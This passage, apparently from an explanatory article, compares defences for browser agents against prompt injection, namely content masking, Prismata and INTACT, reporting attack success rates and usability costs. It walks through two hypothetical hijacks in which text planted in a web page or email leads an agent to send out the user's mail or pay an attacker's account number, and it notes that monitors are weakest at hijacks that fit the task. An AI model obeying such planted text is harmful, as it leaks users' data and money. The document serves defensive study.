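On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, masking made four of 41 kinds of task impossible because they needed free text, such as a contributor's name. Agents could complete these tasks if the user approved each piece of text, but this brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

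The researchers also tested 12 attacks on GitLab. Without a defence, 17 percent succeeded, and with masking none did. When they left only the element containing the planted text unmarked, the rate rose to 6 percent. Few sites mark their content for agents today, so the researchers had a language model infer the marking from the page's structure. It missed 5.8 percent of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com and 8.5 percent on GitLab, and the guarantee no longer holds when such groups are missed.

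Masking would stop hijack A if the mail service marked the text of messages, because the agent would never read the instruction. Hijack B is harder to stop because the agent would request the account number from the plumber's email, and the separate model, after reading the planted text, might return 9038. This is a valid number, so the software would pass it on. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still supply wrong values in this way. Their test tasks include a payment to a shop whose account number the agent has to find in past transactions.

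### Prismata: only the buttons the task needs

Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, leave more of the page visible but limit what the agent can do with it. A web page is a set of nested elements, so every button sits inside a chain of larger ones. Prismata makes two checks:

- One model decides whether the task needs a given button. It receives only the user's request, the button and the chain of elements around it, so planted text elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision.
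- Another check works inwards along the chain and looks for signs of outside content, such as the heading "Reviews", before it reads the content itself. It then hides that content or makes it read-only.

The agent gets the more restrictive result:

permission = minimum (permission from the button check, permission from the content check)

Ordinary code enforces this permission on every click and entry. An attacker can influence both checks only by placing text in a button's own chain with no warning sign before it. Villa and colleagues found this arrangement in 94 of 90,408 cases of outside content on real pages, or about 0.1 percent. A model can still misjudge a button without an attacker.

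In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, a relative drop of about one ninth (3.3 ÷ 29.9).

Attacks that need no extra permission remain possible. To pay the invoice, the agent must be able to read the email, fill in the bank's form and click "Pay", and hijack B needs no other permissions. Prismata might stop hijack A at step 3 by disabling the other messages in the mailbox. If it didn't, it would offer little protection on the strange site, because it assumes that a site's owner is honest, but the attacker built that whole page.

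### INTACT: one element at a time

Iqbal's system, INTACT, relies on web semantics, the rules that determine what each page element can do. A link can open a page and a text box can accept typing, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever text it contains. An ordinary agent loses this protection because it reads the whole page at once, so text in a paragraph can lead it to click a button elsewhere.

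INTACT shows the model one page element at a time, along with the user's request and a bare list of the operations chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element, and software applies the decision only to that element. A planted paragraph can therefore cause at most a click on itself, which the software rejects because paragraphs aren't clickable. INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

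Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with a model instructed to obey planted text. A conventional agent's plan followed the attack on 73.1 percent of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8 percent of the attacks got into the plan, and each could only trigger a request for the user's consent. Most of these attacks used the attacker's own form field or button, which INTACT can't rule out without asking the user. On the same pages without attacks, INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of the 1,091 tasks.

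According to a judging model, 3.7 percent of tasks had a suitable plan only without INTACT. This probably understates the loss, because the judge was uncertain about a third of the plans and nobody carried them out. Planning also took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds.

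INTACT doesn't cover attacks that span several pages, as both plumber hijacks do. Under its basic rule, though, the model that fills in a form never receives text from elsewhere. This would still prevent much of the harm, because the model couldn't copy the user's mail into the form. But it also couldn't copy the account number from the invoice to the bank, so the legitimate payment would fail unless the user typed the number into the request.

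The table gives the likely outcomes for all five limits. They are predictions, since nobody has tested these sessions.

| Limit | Honest payment | Hijack A | Hijack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Goes ahead | Fails if the gate excludes the strange site | Goes ahead |
| Comet's file block | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Content masking | Goes ahead | Fails if the mail service marks messages | Depends on the number returned |
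| Prismata | Goes ahead | May fail at step 3 | Goes ahead |
| INTACT | Fails without the number in the request | Fails | Fails |

### Should limits or monitoring come first?

Iqbal argues that an agent's security has to rest on limits enforced by code that page content can't influence, with a monitor as a backup for whatever those limits allow through. The results for hijack A support this. If the code blocks the unfamiliar site, the mail is never sent out, and nobody has to find one hijack among thousands of legitimate sessions.

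The opposing view is that limits tight enough to be safe remove much of what makes a browser agent useful. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. The measured losses in usefulness seem modest, but they come from tests that suited the limits. Half of the tasks on Nikolić and colleagues' purpose-built sites required no untrusted content, and Iqbal's planner worked on single pages. People want a browser agent partly so that it can take a fact from a stranger's email and use it on another site. A rule against taking the payee from outside text will block both hijack B and the honest payment.

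Limiting an agent's access protects better than monitoring when the task doesn't need the access removed. An agent comparing hotels, for example, doesn't need the user's mailbox. But limits are less of a backstop than they seem, because the hijacks that get past them mostly fit the task, and monitors are worst at detecting those.

For payments, a delay may work better than a stricter ban or another monitor. A bank could hold the first payment to any new account for a day and send the user the account number outside the browser. In hijack B, this would give the user time to call the plumber and cancel the payment. However, a real plumber with a new account would also wait a day for the £240.
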